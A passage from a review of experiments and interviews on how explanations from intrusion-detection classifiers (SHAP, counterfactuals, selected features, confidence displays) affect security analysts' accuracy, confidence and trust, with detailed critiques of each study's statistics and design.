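| "Trust calibration", out of 100 | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Participants were significantly more accurate with the hybrid or the counterfactuals than with the other two formats. They were more accurate with the hybrid than with the counterfactuals, but not significantly so. Counterfactuals took the most time and effort, and participants inspected them for an average of 7.2 seconds per alert. At face value, the hybrid is the best choice because it matched the accuracy of the counterfactuals with less work.

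### How much weight the result can bear

Each format had 96 decisions, so the accuracies correspond to about 62, 68, 75 and 79 correct answers. The statistical evidence looks surprisingly strong for so few decisions. A participant who judges four alerts can only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and if the answers were independent, chance alone would give these scores a standard deviation of about 22 points. The reported test statistic (F = 18.42) implies unexplained variation of only about 9 points. If the variation were 22 points, the same averages would give an F of just under 3, barely past the usual threshold for significance. Scores can vary less if everyone finds the same alerts easy and the same ones hard, but Rajhans doesn't report the standard deviations for accuracy that would help check this.

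Every condition in the experiment included explanatory information. The confidence display comes closest to a prediction-only control, but its hover feature was a kind of counterfactual. The formats also differed in content. If the list of known threats appeared only in the counterfactual panel, participants who read it learned a new fact about the alert, and that fact may have helped them more than the format did. Rajhans does not say whether each alert appeared in every format, so some formats may have had easier alerts.

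*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment outside security, did compare AI advice with and without written explanations. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another, much less than the 17-point difference between Rajhans's best and worst formats. The explanations did not clearly help people tell good advice from bad.

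The "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation, and a higher score means only that participants trusted the system more. Measuring calibration would require comparing their trust with how often the AI's recommendations were right, which Rajhans does not report. Over-reliance cannot be calculated without that number either. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. Rajhans advises designers to aim for well-founded trust instead of maximum trust, but this questionnaire does not measure whether trust is well founded.

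Raees and Papangelis make a similar point about counting how often people change their minds. Rajhans describes the hybrid's 23% as "justified" reversals, but the study's definition includes any change of judgement after reading the explanation. The published figures don't show whether these changes, about 22 of 96 decisions, improved accuracy overall. If all 22 were corrections, the explanations raised accuracy from 59% to 82%. But 17 final answers were wrong, and if all 17 had originally been right, the explanations lowered accuracy from about 95% to 82%.

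Rajhans combined threat patterns from internal security data with artificially generated harmless events, so participants may have learned to recognise the artificial ones. Rajhans is a senior manager at Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor with a commercial interest in AI assistants for analysts. This makes an independent replication more valuable, though it is no reason to dismiss the results. Rajhans calls the design recommendations preliminary because the sample was small.

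A newer experiment on layered explanations found no clear gain in accuracy. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) redesigned a tool that explains possible security flaws in source code, and 24 participants used both the old and new versions. The new version showed the essentials first and details on request. Its usability score rose from 77.3 to 85.0 out of 100, and the odds that a participant proposed a correct fix were 2.6 times higher. But participants were not measurably better or faster at deciding whether a reported flaw was real, and their trust did not change. Johnson and colleagues consider the accuracy result uninformative because the experiment could not show that the two versions were equally good. The new version also had an AI agent that read the project's code before explaining a flaw,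 so the improvements may have little to do with the layers.

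## An experiment on accuracy: explanations of all features or of a selected few

A longer explanation gives an analyst more evidence to check, but much of it may be irrelevant. Singh and colleagues at CSIRO, the Australian science agency, tested whether people judge alerts more accurately when an assistant selects the features worth looking at. Their ContextBuddy study, released in June 2025, measured participants' decisions and found a large gain in accuracy from selecting features. However, it had only 13 participants, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system.

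### The task

Every participant worked in three conditions. In the all-features condition, the explanation covered all the features. In the selected-features condition, it covered only those ContextBuddy had chosen. In the switching condition, participants could move between the two displays.

Each condition had four alerts, and the classifier was wrong about two of them, one false positive and one false negative. Participants used the SHAP bars and the statistics on past alerts to choose one of six classes.

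This is harder than ordinary triage. A participant who noticed that the classifier was wrong still had to find the right class among the other five. Guessing at random would give an accuracy of about 17%, and always accepting the classifier's most probable class would give 50%.

### Where the traffic came from

The six classes come from HIKARI-2021, a public dataset. Ferriyan, Thamrin and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Generating Network Intrusion Detection Dataset Based on Real and Encrypted Synthetic Attack* because few existing datasets contained encrypted attacks. They recorded 39 hours of traffic in the spring of 2021. They attacked three machines running WordPress, Joomla and Drupal, popular programs for managing websites.

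| Class | Source of the traffic | Flows |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Scripted browsers that clicked links, signed in and posted articles | 347,431 |
| Background | Real, unfiltered traffic on the targets' network | 170,151 |
| Probing | Public tools that scan websites for weaknesses | 23,388 |
| Brute force | A script guessing passwords on login pages through a browser | 5,884 |
| Brute force XML | A script guessing passwords through XML-RPC, an interface for other programs | 5,145 |
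| Cryptominer | Malicious cryptocurrency mining, found in the background traffic | 3,279 |

Benign and background traffic differ in origin, not in danger, so an analyst doing triage would have no reason to tell them apart. In the study, however, calling alert 640 "benign" instead of "background" would have counted as an error, even though an analyst would dismiss the alert either way. Confusing the two kinds of brute force would also count as an error, though it would barely affect the decision to escalate. Accuracy on six classes can therefore understate how well someone would do at triage.

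The labels may contain errors. Ferriyan and colleagues used addresses, ports and protocol to label the traffic they generated. They captured the background traffic without a firewall and acknowledge that it could contain attacks. The monitoring program Zeek found the cryptocurrency mining, which they moved into its own class, and they found no other attacks. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, warns that labels based on attack times and addresses are prone to error, and cites analyses that found such errors in several popular datasets. This is not evidence that any of the study's 12 alerts had the wrong label, but each alert made up a quarter of a condition's score, so one wrong label would matter a lot.

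Attacks make up about 7% of the flows in HIKARI-2021, and the four standard classifiers that Ferriyan and colleagues tried were 98% to 99% accurate. Singh and colleagues had to pick out misclassified flows to get a test in which the classifier was wrong half the time. This is a sensible way to study mistakes when each person sees only a few alerts.

### How the assistant chose features

HIKARI-2021 has 86 columns. Seven hold labels or identify the flow and its endpoints, and the other 79 hold measurements. With one SHAP value per measurement for each of six classes, a full explanation of one flow would contain 474 numbers, most of little use to an analyst deciding whether an alert is real.

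An experienced analyst would know which measurements to check first. ContextBuddy learns this kind of habit by imitation learning, which trains a program to reproduce an expert's choices. Singh and colleagues treat an investigation as a series of choices about what to look at next, given what the analyst has already seen about the alert. The assistant learns from records of many investigations, so analysts don't have to explain their choices. It learns which information they tend to consult for which alerts and suggests the same kind of information for a new one.

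In this study, the assistant learned from simulated analysts. These were programs trained by reinforcement learning, which means they tried different actions and learned to repeat those that earned rewards. Simulated analysts can easily produce thousands of investigations, but the features that help a program classify a flow may not help a person. The experiment therefore tested whether people benefit from features that helped a machine. Whether an assistant can pass on human analysts' expertise is still an open question.

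### More correct answers in less time

The 13 participants made 52 decisions in each condition.

| | All features | Selected features | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 34 of 52 | 45 of 52 | 34 of 52 |
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Average time in seconds | 187 | 142 | 183 |

Explaining only selected features, rather than all of them, raised accuracy by 21.1 percentage points (p = 0.008) and cut the average time by 24% (p = 0.01). Both accuracy and speed improved, although improving one often worsens the other. Participants gave about 74% more correct answers per unit of time with selected features.

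The gain was 11 extra correct answers, or slightly less than one per person. Seven of these came from the false-positive alerts, where each condition had only 13 decisions, so accuracy rose by 54 points. On the other three types combined, there were four extra correct answers out of 39, a rise of about 10 points.

If that pattern held in a SOC, it would be very useful, because false alarms take up much of analysts' time. But each participant judged only one false-positive alert in each condition, so the seven extra answers depend on how participants handled two particular alerts. The classifier was also visibly uncertain about both, as it was about every misclassified alert in the study, so the study did not test whether selected features would help with a false alarm that the classifier was 99% confident about.

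The right answer to a false-positive alert is always one of two overlapping harmless classes, "benign" or "background". In the all-features condition, some participants may have recognised a flow as harmless but picked the wrong harmless class. If selected features only helped them choose between the two, their score would rise without any improvement in triage.

### Why selected features might help

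The study had no prediction-only control, so the 21-point gain is evidence that showing selected features is better than showing all of them, but not that showing an explanation is better than showing none. If people who saw only the prediction had scored 80%, for example, the full explanation would have lowered accuracy, and selecting features would mostly have restored it.

The simplest explanation for the gain is that participants had less to read and spent more of their attention on features that mattered. The shorter times fit this explanation.

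The selected features may also have pointed to the right class more often, since the classifier's probabilities depend on which features it uses. The assistant alone scored 75%, while the classifier was right about only half of the alerts in the test. The display did not recommend a class, but participants could see which one had the most support. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better evidence rather than from evidence that was easier to read.

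In both conditions, though, participants did better than they would have by always following the software, perhaps because they also compared the flow with past alerts. Following the assistant, which was 75% accurate, would have given them 39 correct answers out of 52, but they gave 45. In the all-features condition, following the classifier would have given them 26, but they gave 34.

A fairer test of the assistant would include a third display with equally few features, chosen by a simple rule such as the largest SHAP values. If people did just as well with that display, the benefit would come from showing fewer features, and training an assistant on analysts' habits would be unnecessary. Adding a group that saw the assistant's preferred class without bars would show how much of the gain came from better advice.

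Evidence from outside security supports selecting features. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments, with 118 and 161 participants, in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. A classifier with 85.2% accuracy made a prediction, and LIME highlighted the ten words that most influenced the prediction. The selective version greyed out the highlighted words that people would probably consider irrelevant.

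The researchers trained a small model to predict those words, using human judgements about ten other reviews. In the first experiment, each participant supplied these judgements, either by naming important words or by criticising the classifier's highlights. In the second, a panel of similar people supplied them for all participants. Participants in the first experiment then judged 20 new reviews, and the classifier was wrong about half of them, the same proportion as in ContextBuddy.

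Lai and colleagues found evidence that selective explanations improved decisions and reduced over-reliance. This makes ContextBuddy's result more believable, because the idea worked with far more people and a different way of choosing features. However, their study also compared selective explanations with unselected ones, so it has the same gap. The researchers attribute some of the benefits to people being able to give their own input, which ContextBuddy's participants could not do because the assistant had learned from programs.

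Selecting features can also hide evidence that an analyst needs. Lai and colleagues warn that removing features loses information about how the classifier works, so they greyed words out instead of deleting them. They distinguish between selecting features that people find relevant and those that people find surprising, and suggest the second for finding a model's mistakes. If a classifier raised an alert because of an irrelevant port number, a selector that favours relevant features would leave the port number out, and the alert would seem more justified than it was. In ContextBuddy's test, the selected features clearly helped with false positives overall, but two alerts are too few to show how often selection would hide a mistake.

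### When the two displays disagreed

Participants in the switching condition could view all features or only the selected ones. They gave 34 correct answers, the same number as with all features, and took almost as long, even though the selected features alone had produced 45 correct answers.

In discussions after the study, participants described seeing "two versions" of the assistant, which may explain the result. They decided easily when both versions pointed to the same class, but when the versions differed, they went back to the charts and tried to work out which one to believe. Some then followed the assistant, while others trusted their own reading.

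Comparing the two displays was reasonable, but they could easily share a mistake because both described the same flow and relied on models trained on the same kind of data. Agreement between them was therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two analysts who had looked at different logs. Disagreement was a useful warning, but to judge which version was right, a participant would need to know how often each was correct in similar cases.

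The result seems to conflict with Rajhans's experiment, in which a layered display with optional detail had the highest accuracy, but the two designs offered different information. Rajhans's button opened written reasons for a recommendation already on the screen, while ContextBuddy's switch could reveal support for a different class, which gave participants a new problem to solve.

The account from the discussions is plausible and consistent with the longer times. But the switching condition always came last, so fatigue could also explain the fall in accuracy. Practice would have helped participants in that condition, but evidently not enough to prevent the fall.

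The switching condition also had its own four alerts, which may have been harder. Each alert received 13 answers, and the switching and selected-features conditions differed by 11 correct answers, so replacing one alert that almost everyone got right with one that almost everyone got wrong would be enough to produce the entire difference. To separate the effect of switching from the effect of the alerts, the study would have needed to rotate the alerts through all three conditions and vary the order. The result is a good reason to test switching properly, but not to remove it from a product.

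### How much 13 people can show

The comparison between all features and selected features gives the stronger result, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. With 13 participants, a p-value of 0.008 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 6 to 36 percentage points. A gain of 6 points might not justify building and maintaining an assistant, but a gain of 36 would be remarkable.

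Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. With this much variation between participants, a difference of less than about 15 points would not have been statistically significant. If the true gain were 10 points, any significant gain found in a study of this size would be an overestimate. Researchers who replicate the experiment should therefore expect a smaller effect and recruit more people.

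Singh and colleagues report a statistical power of 0.8, which normally means that a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Researchers usually calculate power before an experiment to decide how many people they need, but Singh and colleagues calculated it afterwards. When such a calculation uses the observed effect, it mostly restates the p-value. In any study, a result with p = 0.05 has an "observed power" of about 50%, and one with p = 0.008 has about 75%. The reported power is therefore no additional evidence that 13 participants were enough.

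None of the participants was a professional analyst, and it is hard to predict how professionals would have done. They might benefit less because they already know which features to check and can ignore the rest, or more because they understand what an unusual packet rate means once the assistant has highlighted it. Working analysts can also look up the machine's history or ask its owner what happened, which could matter more than how the flow statistics are presented. The study is most relevant to beginners who have to judge an unfamiliar alert from its features.

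Four alerts per condition is very few, even for beginners. Testing more people on the same 12 alerts would show more precisely how people respond to those alerts, but not whether the assistant chooses well for other alerts. A larger study would need many more alerts, including some that the classifier got wrong with high confidence.

### Results with simulated analysts

Singh and colleagues also tested ContextBuddy on simulated analysts, which could judge far more alerts than 13 people. They used HIKARI-2021 and a second dataset, UNSW-NB15, in which a commercial attack tool had generated the traffic. They measured the F1 score, which is high only when precision and sensitivity are both high. With the assistant's help, the score rose by 2.5% on HIKARI-2021 and by 9% on UNSW-NB15.

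These results show that the chosen features contained useful information for classification. They are weak evidence about human analysts, because a program doesn't get tired, overlook a chart or wonder which of two displays to trust. The assistant was also trained on simulated analysts, so it is unsurprising that it suited other simulated analysts.

The assistance also reversed roughly 15 decisions that the simulated analysts had originally got right. Average accuracy still improved because the assistance corrected more mistakes than it introduced, but in a SOC each reversal could be a real attack that an analyst had caught and then dismissed on the assistant's advice.

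## What happens to confidence and trust

ContextBuddy's participants rated their confidence in each decision, and these ratings changed much less than their accuracy did. Confidence in a decision is separate from the classifier's probability and from trust in the system. For alert 640, for example, a participant could reject the classifier's brute-force prediction (probability 0.39), be 80% sure that "background" was right, and still rate trust in the system at 5 out of 7.

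### Measuring calibration

A well-calibrated person who is 80% sure of each of ten decisions should get about eight right. The simplest measure of calibration is average confidence minus the percentage of correct decisions. Someone who is 80% sure of each decision but gets only six of ten right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A negative result means underconfidence.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out when average confidence is compared with accuracy. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure about each of 50 alerts and gets 35 right (70%), then is 60% sure about each of another 50 and gets 40 right (80%). Average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the gap is zero, even though the analyst was 20 points overconfident on the first group and 20 points underconfident on the second.

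The expected calibration error (ECE) solves this by grouping decisions with similar confidence:

ECE = Σ (*n*(*b*) / *N*) × |accuracy(*b*) − confidence(*b*)|

Here *n*(*b*) is the number of decisions in group *b*, and *N* is the total. In the example, the error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20, or 20 points.

Good calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. An analyst who is 75% sure of every decision and right 75% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but a colleague could not tell from the ratings which decisions to check.

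### Confidence, trust and workload in the ContextBuddy study

| | All features | Selected features | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 79.9% | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Confidence minus accuracy, in points | +14.5 | −1.9 | +14.2 |
| Trust, out of 7 | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |
| Workload rating | 3.53 | 3.36 | 3.88 |

The third row is calculated from the averages that Singh and colleagues published. Participants were overconfident by about 14 points in two conditions, but their confidence roughly matched their accuracy when they saw only selected features. This difference came mainly from accuracy, which was 21 points higher with selected features than with all features, while confidence was only 5 points higher. Singh and colleagues reported no statistically significant change in confidence.

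Opposite errors could cancel out in these averages, as in the example above. The averages are also imprecise because each condition had 52 decisions. The accuracy figure for all features has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the overconfidence is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 14 points.

The gap between confidence and accuracy also depends on which alerts analysts see. Psychologists have found that people tend to be more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, because their confidence falls less than their accuracy as questions get harder. In ContextBuddy, the classifier was wrong on half the alerts. Analysts given an easier mix might show a smaller gap, or none, with the same display.

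Trust did not rise with accuracy. It was highest with all features, although always following the software would have been right about 50% of the time in that condition and 75% of the time with selected features. The difference in trust was only 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, from 13 people and without a reported significance test, so it isn't good evidence that trust fell. In Rajhans's experiment, by contrast, the format with the highest accuracy also had the highest trust.

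Workload was highest in the switching condition, which fits participants' accounts of trying to reconcile two displays. The paper gives no significance test for this difference.

*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* relied on self-reports from 15 participants and left behavioural measures of reliance to future work. ContextBuddy's trust ratings suggest that such self-reports can miss a large change in how well people decide.

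### How a displayed probability affects a person's confidence

In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI's stated confidence influences people's confidence in their own judgement. They asked 270 online participants to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and reported an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was close to well calibrated overall.

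In the middle stage, participants gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's. Even so, their average confidence moved closer to 80.4%. After the AI was removed, their confidence moved partway back but stayed closer to 80.4% than at the start. The shifts were small to moderate, about 0.42 and 0.30 standard deviations.

Participants' own accuracy averaged 64% and did not change significantly between stages. A shift in confidence towards 80% would therefore typically make someone who started at 70% more overconfident and someone who started at 95% less so. A well-calibrated AI can worsen a person's calibration because its confidence reflects its own accuracy, not the person's.

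The experiment had no group that worked alone throughout, so practice might explain some of the change. But practice alone would not easily explain why confidence moved away from the AI's level again in the last stage.

Half of the participants learned after each question whether they had been right, and their confidence in the last stage was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. Analysts often lack such feedback, since someone who wrongly dismisses an alert may never find out unless the attack surfaces later. The group without feedback therefore probably reflects their situation better.

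These participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, with no explanations. If an explanation display also includes a probability, that number alone could change analysts' confidence, so a prediction-only control needs to show the same probability.

### A simulation of misleading confidence displays

Chowdhury and Tanvir also tested a display that could lead analysts to miss attacks. They used no human analysts, only a simulation with fixed escalation rules, run on traffic from the UNSW-NB15 dataset with two classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest. In the baseline, the simulated analyst escalated every alert with an attack probability of at least 0.5. In the "misaligned" condition, the screen showed the classifier's uncorrected probability, and the researchers assumed that the analyst would then escalate only at 0.7 or above.

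| | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks, baseline | 23,693 | 27,400 |
| Missed attacks, misaligned | 32,490 | 27,509 |
| False alarms, baseline | 12,959 | 12,034 |
| False alarms, misaligned | 9,285 | 7,681 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased missed attacks by 37% (8,797 attacks) with logistic regression and by 0.4% (109 attacks) with the random forest. These are the attacks to which each classifier assigned a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. The number of missed attacks could not have fallen, because a stricter threshold can never catch more attacks.

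With the random forest, the misaligned display even did slightly better by the researchers' standard, which counts a missed attack as ten false alarms. The weighted error total fell from 286,034 to 282,771.

The simulation shows that the harm from an overly strict analyst depends on the classifier. The researchers assumed that seeing an uncorrected probability makes analysts strict, so the simulation cannot show that it does. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, gives some reason to doubt that people apply a simple threshold. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers, while explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

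### Assertive and hedged wording

The wording on a screen can also convey certainty. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), participants triaged a series of alerts in a simulated SOC, where an AI gave recommendations with brief explanations. The participants, some of whom were not professional SOC analysts, were more likely to accept assertive recommendations than hedged ones, and some cited the system's tone as a reason. Frequent high-confidence recommendations also moved participants towards automatic acceptance faster, while early mistakes by the AI left them sceptical even after it improved.

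These findings are plausible, but the paper gives no number of participants, effect sizes or statistical tests. They are also hard to interpret because every participant saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same system behaviour. The assertive recommendations may have accompanied more convincing alerts, and it is unclear how some participants could have seen early mistakes while others saw a run of correct recommendations. A better test would randomly assign people to see the same alert with either assertive or hedged wording.

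### Extra information can lower confidence or raise it

In an older experiment outside security, extra information improved people's predictions of a classifier's labels but slightly lowered their confidence. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked 149 online participants to predict whether an image classifier would label each photograph as related to baseball. After a first block of 20 images, one group also saw the four images closest to each photograph in the classifier's internal feature space.

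In the last block, this group correctly predicted an average of 14.3 of the classifier's 20 labels, compared with 12.8 for the control group. Its average confidence over the last two blocks was 4.75 out of 7, compared with 4.89 for the control group. The difference in confidence is tiny, and its reported significance is overstated because the test treated all 5,960 ratings as independent, although each person gave 40 of them.

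The gain in prediction is also less impressive than it looks. The classifier labeled 14 images correctly in every block, so a participant who always expected it to be right would have scored 14. Seeing similar images mostly brought participants up to that score.

Seeing the similar images also made participants worse at labelling the photographs themselves. They labelled 93.4% correctly in the last block, compared with about 98% in the control group. An analyst's job is to judge the event, so an explanation that helped analysts predict the classifier but made them worse at recognising attacks would not be worth showing.

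*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite change in confidence, based on a much larger set of decisions. It covers 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets, one of real financial transactions and four public ones on subjects such as credit and maternal health. Participants saw either one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in how they filled in "unknown" features, or no explanation as a control.

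Participants decided whether each case was risky and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. Three of the eight versions raised confidence substantially, with odds ratios of 1.49, 1.55 and 1.58. If analysts called their confidence "strong" in 40% of cases without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to 51%.

No version reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out effects that would matter in practice. The version with the largest effect on confidence had an odds ratio of 0.99 for accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 1.44. If accuracy without an explanation were 75%, that interval would correspond to accuracy between 67% and 81% with one.

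Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see the result as a warning of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The concern is reasonable, but higher confidence with the same accuracy is not harmful if people were underconfident to begin with. Ratings of "weak", "moderate" and "strong" cannot show whether they were, because these labels do not correspond to particular probabilities of being right.

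More troublingly, for the same increase in the model's error, the odds of a correct decision fell by 81%, but the odds of a higher confidence rating fell by only 20%. Some of the drop in accuracy may be due to cases that are difficult for people and models alike. Still, participants' confidence was only a weak sign of when they were likely to be wrong.

In fraud review, explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, so the slightly higher confidence with ContextBuddy's selected features may not be a general effect. Professional analysts were about 12% faster than other participants on typical cases but not detectably more accurate or confident. Fraud review resembles alert triage because people check cases that a model has scored, but fraud analysts work with different evidence, so these findings may not carry over to intrusion alerts.

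### ExTriage's reported gains

The most dramatic results for security analysts come from *An Explainable AI-Based Alert Triage Framework for Security Operations Centres* (Poinkar and Kazi, 2026). Its system, ExTriage, combines a new classifier, SHAP explanations, counterfactuals and a module that ranks alerts by urgency. Poinkar and Kazi report that 24 professional SOC analysts cut their average time per alert from 47 to 8.2 seconds and improved in accuracy, decision confidence and "trust calibration".

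The methods section describes three conditions with 30 alerts each:

| What analysts saw | Average seconds per alert |
|---|---|
| Label only | 47.3 |
| Label and SHAP | 15.4 |
| Label, SHAP and counterfactual | 8.2 |

If the labels in all three conditions came from the same classifier, the label-only condition would be a prediction-only control. But elsewhere the paper calls the 47-second condition an "Analyst-Only Baseline". If those analysts worked without labels, the drop to 8.2 seconds includes the benefit of both the classifier and the explanations.

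The role of the urgency ranking is also unclear. The methods section does not include it in any condition, but another table attributes the 8.2 seconds to "Human + XAI-Triage", which could mean the full system. The reported 70.8% fall in false positives, from 17.1% to 5.0%, is even less informative about explanations, because the 5.0% reflects the whole system plus the analysts' decisions.

Comparing SHAP alone with SHAP plus counterfactuals avoids the confusion about labels. Adding counterfactuals raised accuracy by 7.3 points and improved the Brier score by 0.089. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. An analyst who is 80% sure scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 when right and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 when wrong.

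A better Brier score does not necessarily mean better-calibrated confidence. If analysts were 80% sure of every decision, a 7.3-point rise in accuracy would improve the score by 0.044, about half of the reported improvement, without any change in their confidence. Poinkar and Kazi don't explain how they obtained probabilities from the analysts. They also report neither confidence ratings nor accuracy for each condition, so no published numbers support the claim about decision confidence.

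The speed is also surprising, since analysts supposedly became faster as they had more to read, and the system took a median of 3.8 seconds to produce its output. Counterfactuals were the slowest format in Rajhans's experiment, but Poinkar and Kazi suggest that they help analysts settle ambiguous cases sooner. Analysts could also have become faster through practice if they all saw the conditions in the order listed, and their paper does not say whether the order varied.

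Other parts of the paper also seem careless. For example, it cites an article on companies' adoption of generative AI to support a claim that analysts lose accuracy under heavy alert loads. The fall from 47 to 8.2 seconds is not a sound basis for estimating how much time explanations would save a SOC until another team reproduces it with a clearly defined label-only control.

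## What analysts say when they interpret explanations

Researchers have used interviews and surveys to ask people who work in security what they look for in an explanation and what they make of a feature they have never used, which accuracy scores and confidence ratings don't show. Most of the interviewees wanted to know what an alert meant for their own network and what to do next, and a list of features covers only part of that. These are opinions, though, and few of the people who gave them had to decide whether an alert was real.

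### SHAP and LIME in one SOC

In an early study, *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people who worked in or supported the same SOC. Most had a master's degree and considered themselves experienced.

Participants first saw an alert from the rule-based IDS Suricata, along with the rule behind it. The rule raised an alert when one address sent more than 50 connection-opening packets in a second, which suggests that someone is scanning the network. They compared this with a scanning alert from a neural network, presented without an explanation, with LIME and with SHAP. Each explanation listed the three most influential features, and participants also received a summary of the training data and a short text about the features. SHAP produced this list:

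| Feature | Value in the flow | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | IPv6 "no next header" | 0.18 |
| Time to live, from the sender | 254 | 0.14 |
| TCP window size, from the sender | 0 | 0.09 |

Participants found the Suricata alert detailed and easy to understand, which is unsurprising because most were used to such alerts. The neural network's alert gave them a better overview of the data but took more knowledge to interpret. They didn't expect either kind to be faster to analyse, and they couldn't see how to influence the network's future predictions.

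Unfamiliar features interested the analysts most. One participant said SHAP and LIME showed values "I never would have thought of checking", and expected to work faster by starting with the most important ones. Eriksson and Grov give the protocol feature as an example.

An unfamiliar feature can also be a warning sign. Time to live is a counter that drops by one at each router, so a value of 254 usually means a packet started at 255 and passed through one router. That depends on the sender's system and its distance from the sensor, not on the sender's intent. The training data came from UNSW-NB15, so the model may have learned to recognise the tool that generated the attacks. The window size probably adds nothing, because a flow that doesn't use TCP has no TCP window. An analyst who started checking these values on a real network could waste a lot of time. The interviews didn't test whether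 participants could tell a useful discovery from a coincidence in the data.

Eriksson and Grov had planned to hide the details of machine learning from analysts. They considered global explanations, which describe how a model behaves overall, a tool for developers. They changed their minds because many participants wanted global explanations and more detail than SHAP and LIME gave them.

Participants also asked for information that no feature attribution contains. They wanted to know which machines were internal, which services were running and where the sensor was, since its position relative to the firewall affects what traffic it records. They also wanted earlier analyses of the same type of alert and the past precision of the rule or model that raised it. Past precision would be especially useful for a doubtful alert.

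### Checking the classifier and understanding the event

Global explanations and past precision help an analyst judge the classifier, while the layout of the network helps them judge the event. In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) found that practitioners wanted explanations for both purposes. They interviewed 18 people between November 2021 and September 2022. Only two had the title of security analyst, seven were managers, and the others were engineers, researchers, developers and a penetration tester. Seven participants worked on intrusion detection and four analysed alerts.

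The interviewers described four kinds of explanation and asked whether each would help.

| Explanation | Expected it to help | Had met something similar | Would use it to check the classifier | Would use it to understand the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 15 | 3 | 7 | 5 (with history) |
| Classifier's confidence | 14 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Similar past examples | 16 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
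| Highlighted history of the file or address | 16 | 4 | 2 | 5 (with features) |

At least 14 of the 18 participants liked each idea, so it is hard to tell from these counts which is best. Most participants were also judging from a description, without having used what was described. The last two columns are more informative. Nobody expected the classifier's confidence to help them understand an event, and few wanted to use past cases to check the classifier.

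Participants disagreed about confidence scores. One manager would have used them to set a policy, such as investigating everything below 70% by hand, though this would let through mistakes the tool made with high confidence. A researcher said that a result with "72% confidence" would make security people nervous, because they want a tool to be either right or wrong.

Similar examples can also help analysts spot classification errors. A security engineer said that if the classifier flagged a packet after letting an identical one through, both would need investigating, because the new alert might be a false alarm or the earlier packet might have been a missed attack. A developer said that the nearest matches from the organisation's own environment were practical, but that matches from everywhere "confused people".

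### Local context, linked alerts and next steps

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 security professionals and interviewed 24 over three months for *Too Much to Trust?*. The interviewees were nine Tier 1, eleven Tier 2 and four Tier 3 analysts, with one to seven years of experience. The survey included screenshots of two dashboards with feature attributions, confidence scores and attack timelines. Some interviewees also read explanations that an OpenAI model had written for realistic alerts. The paper gives no percentages from the survey, so its findings rest mainly on the interviews.

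Interviewees cared more about indicators of compromise (traces of a known attack, such as a malicious domain) and next steps than about how a model works internally. "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations," one analyst said. Participants rarely mentioned using charts of feature attributions or measures of uncertainty while working on a live alert, but some thought feature attributions would help them investigate more deeply or explain a risk to others.

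Participants also wanted explanations to fit their own organisation. A SOC manager would have found a percentage more meaningful with "some context about how that percentage was generated", which could include the logs or past incidents behind it. Another participant complained that a popular detection platform lacked the organisation's perspective.

Analysts often have to work out whether several alerts belong to the same attack, and interviewees said that current tools rarely help. For example, a phishing email followed by a user gaining administrator rights is more worrying than either event alone. SHAP and LIME explain one prediction at a time, so even a perfectly faithful attribution would not show whether alerts are connected.

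Ndichu and colleagues report that two of the most persistent barriers to using explanations in a SOC are weak integration with other tools and explanations that don't match security concepts. They also describe PAIEL, a system that gives a language model extra information about the protocol and context of a network event. Analysts judged its explanations more accurate and actionable than those from the same kind of model without the extra information.

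There was less agreement about next steps. One manager in Mink and colleagues' study wanted a tool to list the addresses and ports to block, but thought specific advice was riskier than a general explanation. Another said their SOC already had playbooks, which are approved instructions for responding to particular events. A tool's advice might repeat a playbook or contradict it. An engineer wanted to see how 50 colleagues had prioritised similar alerts. That could save time if the colleagues had investigated the alerts, but if they had copied each other, their agreement could make a wrong priority look well supported.

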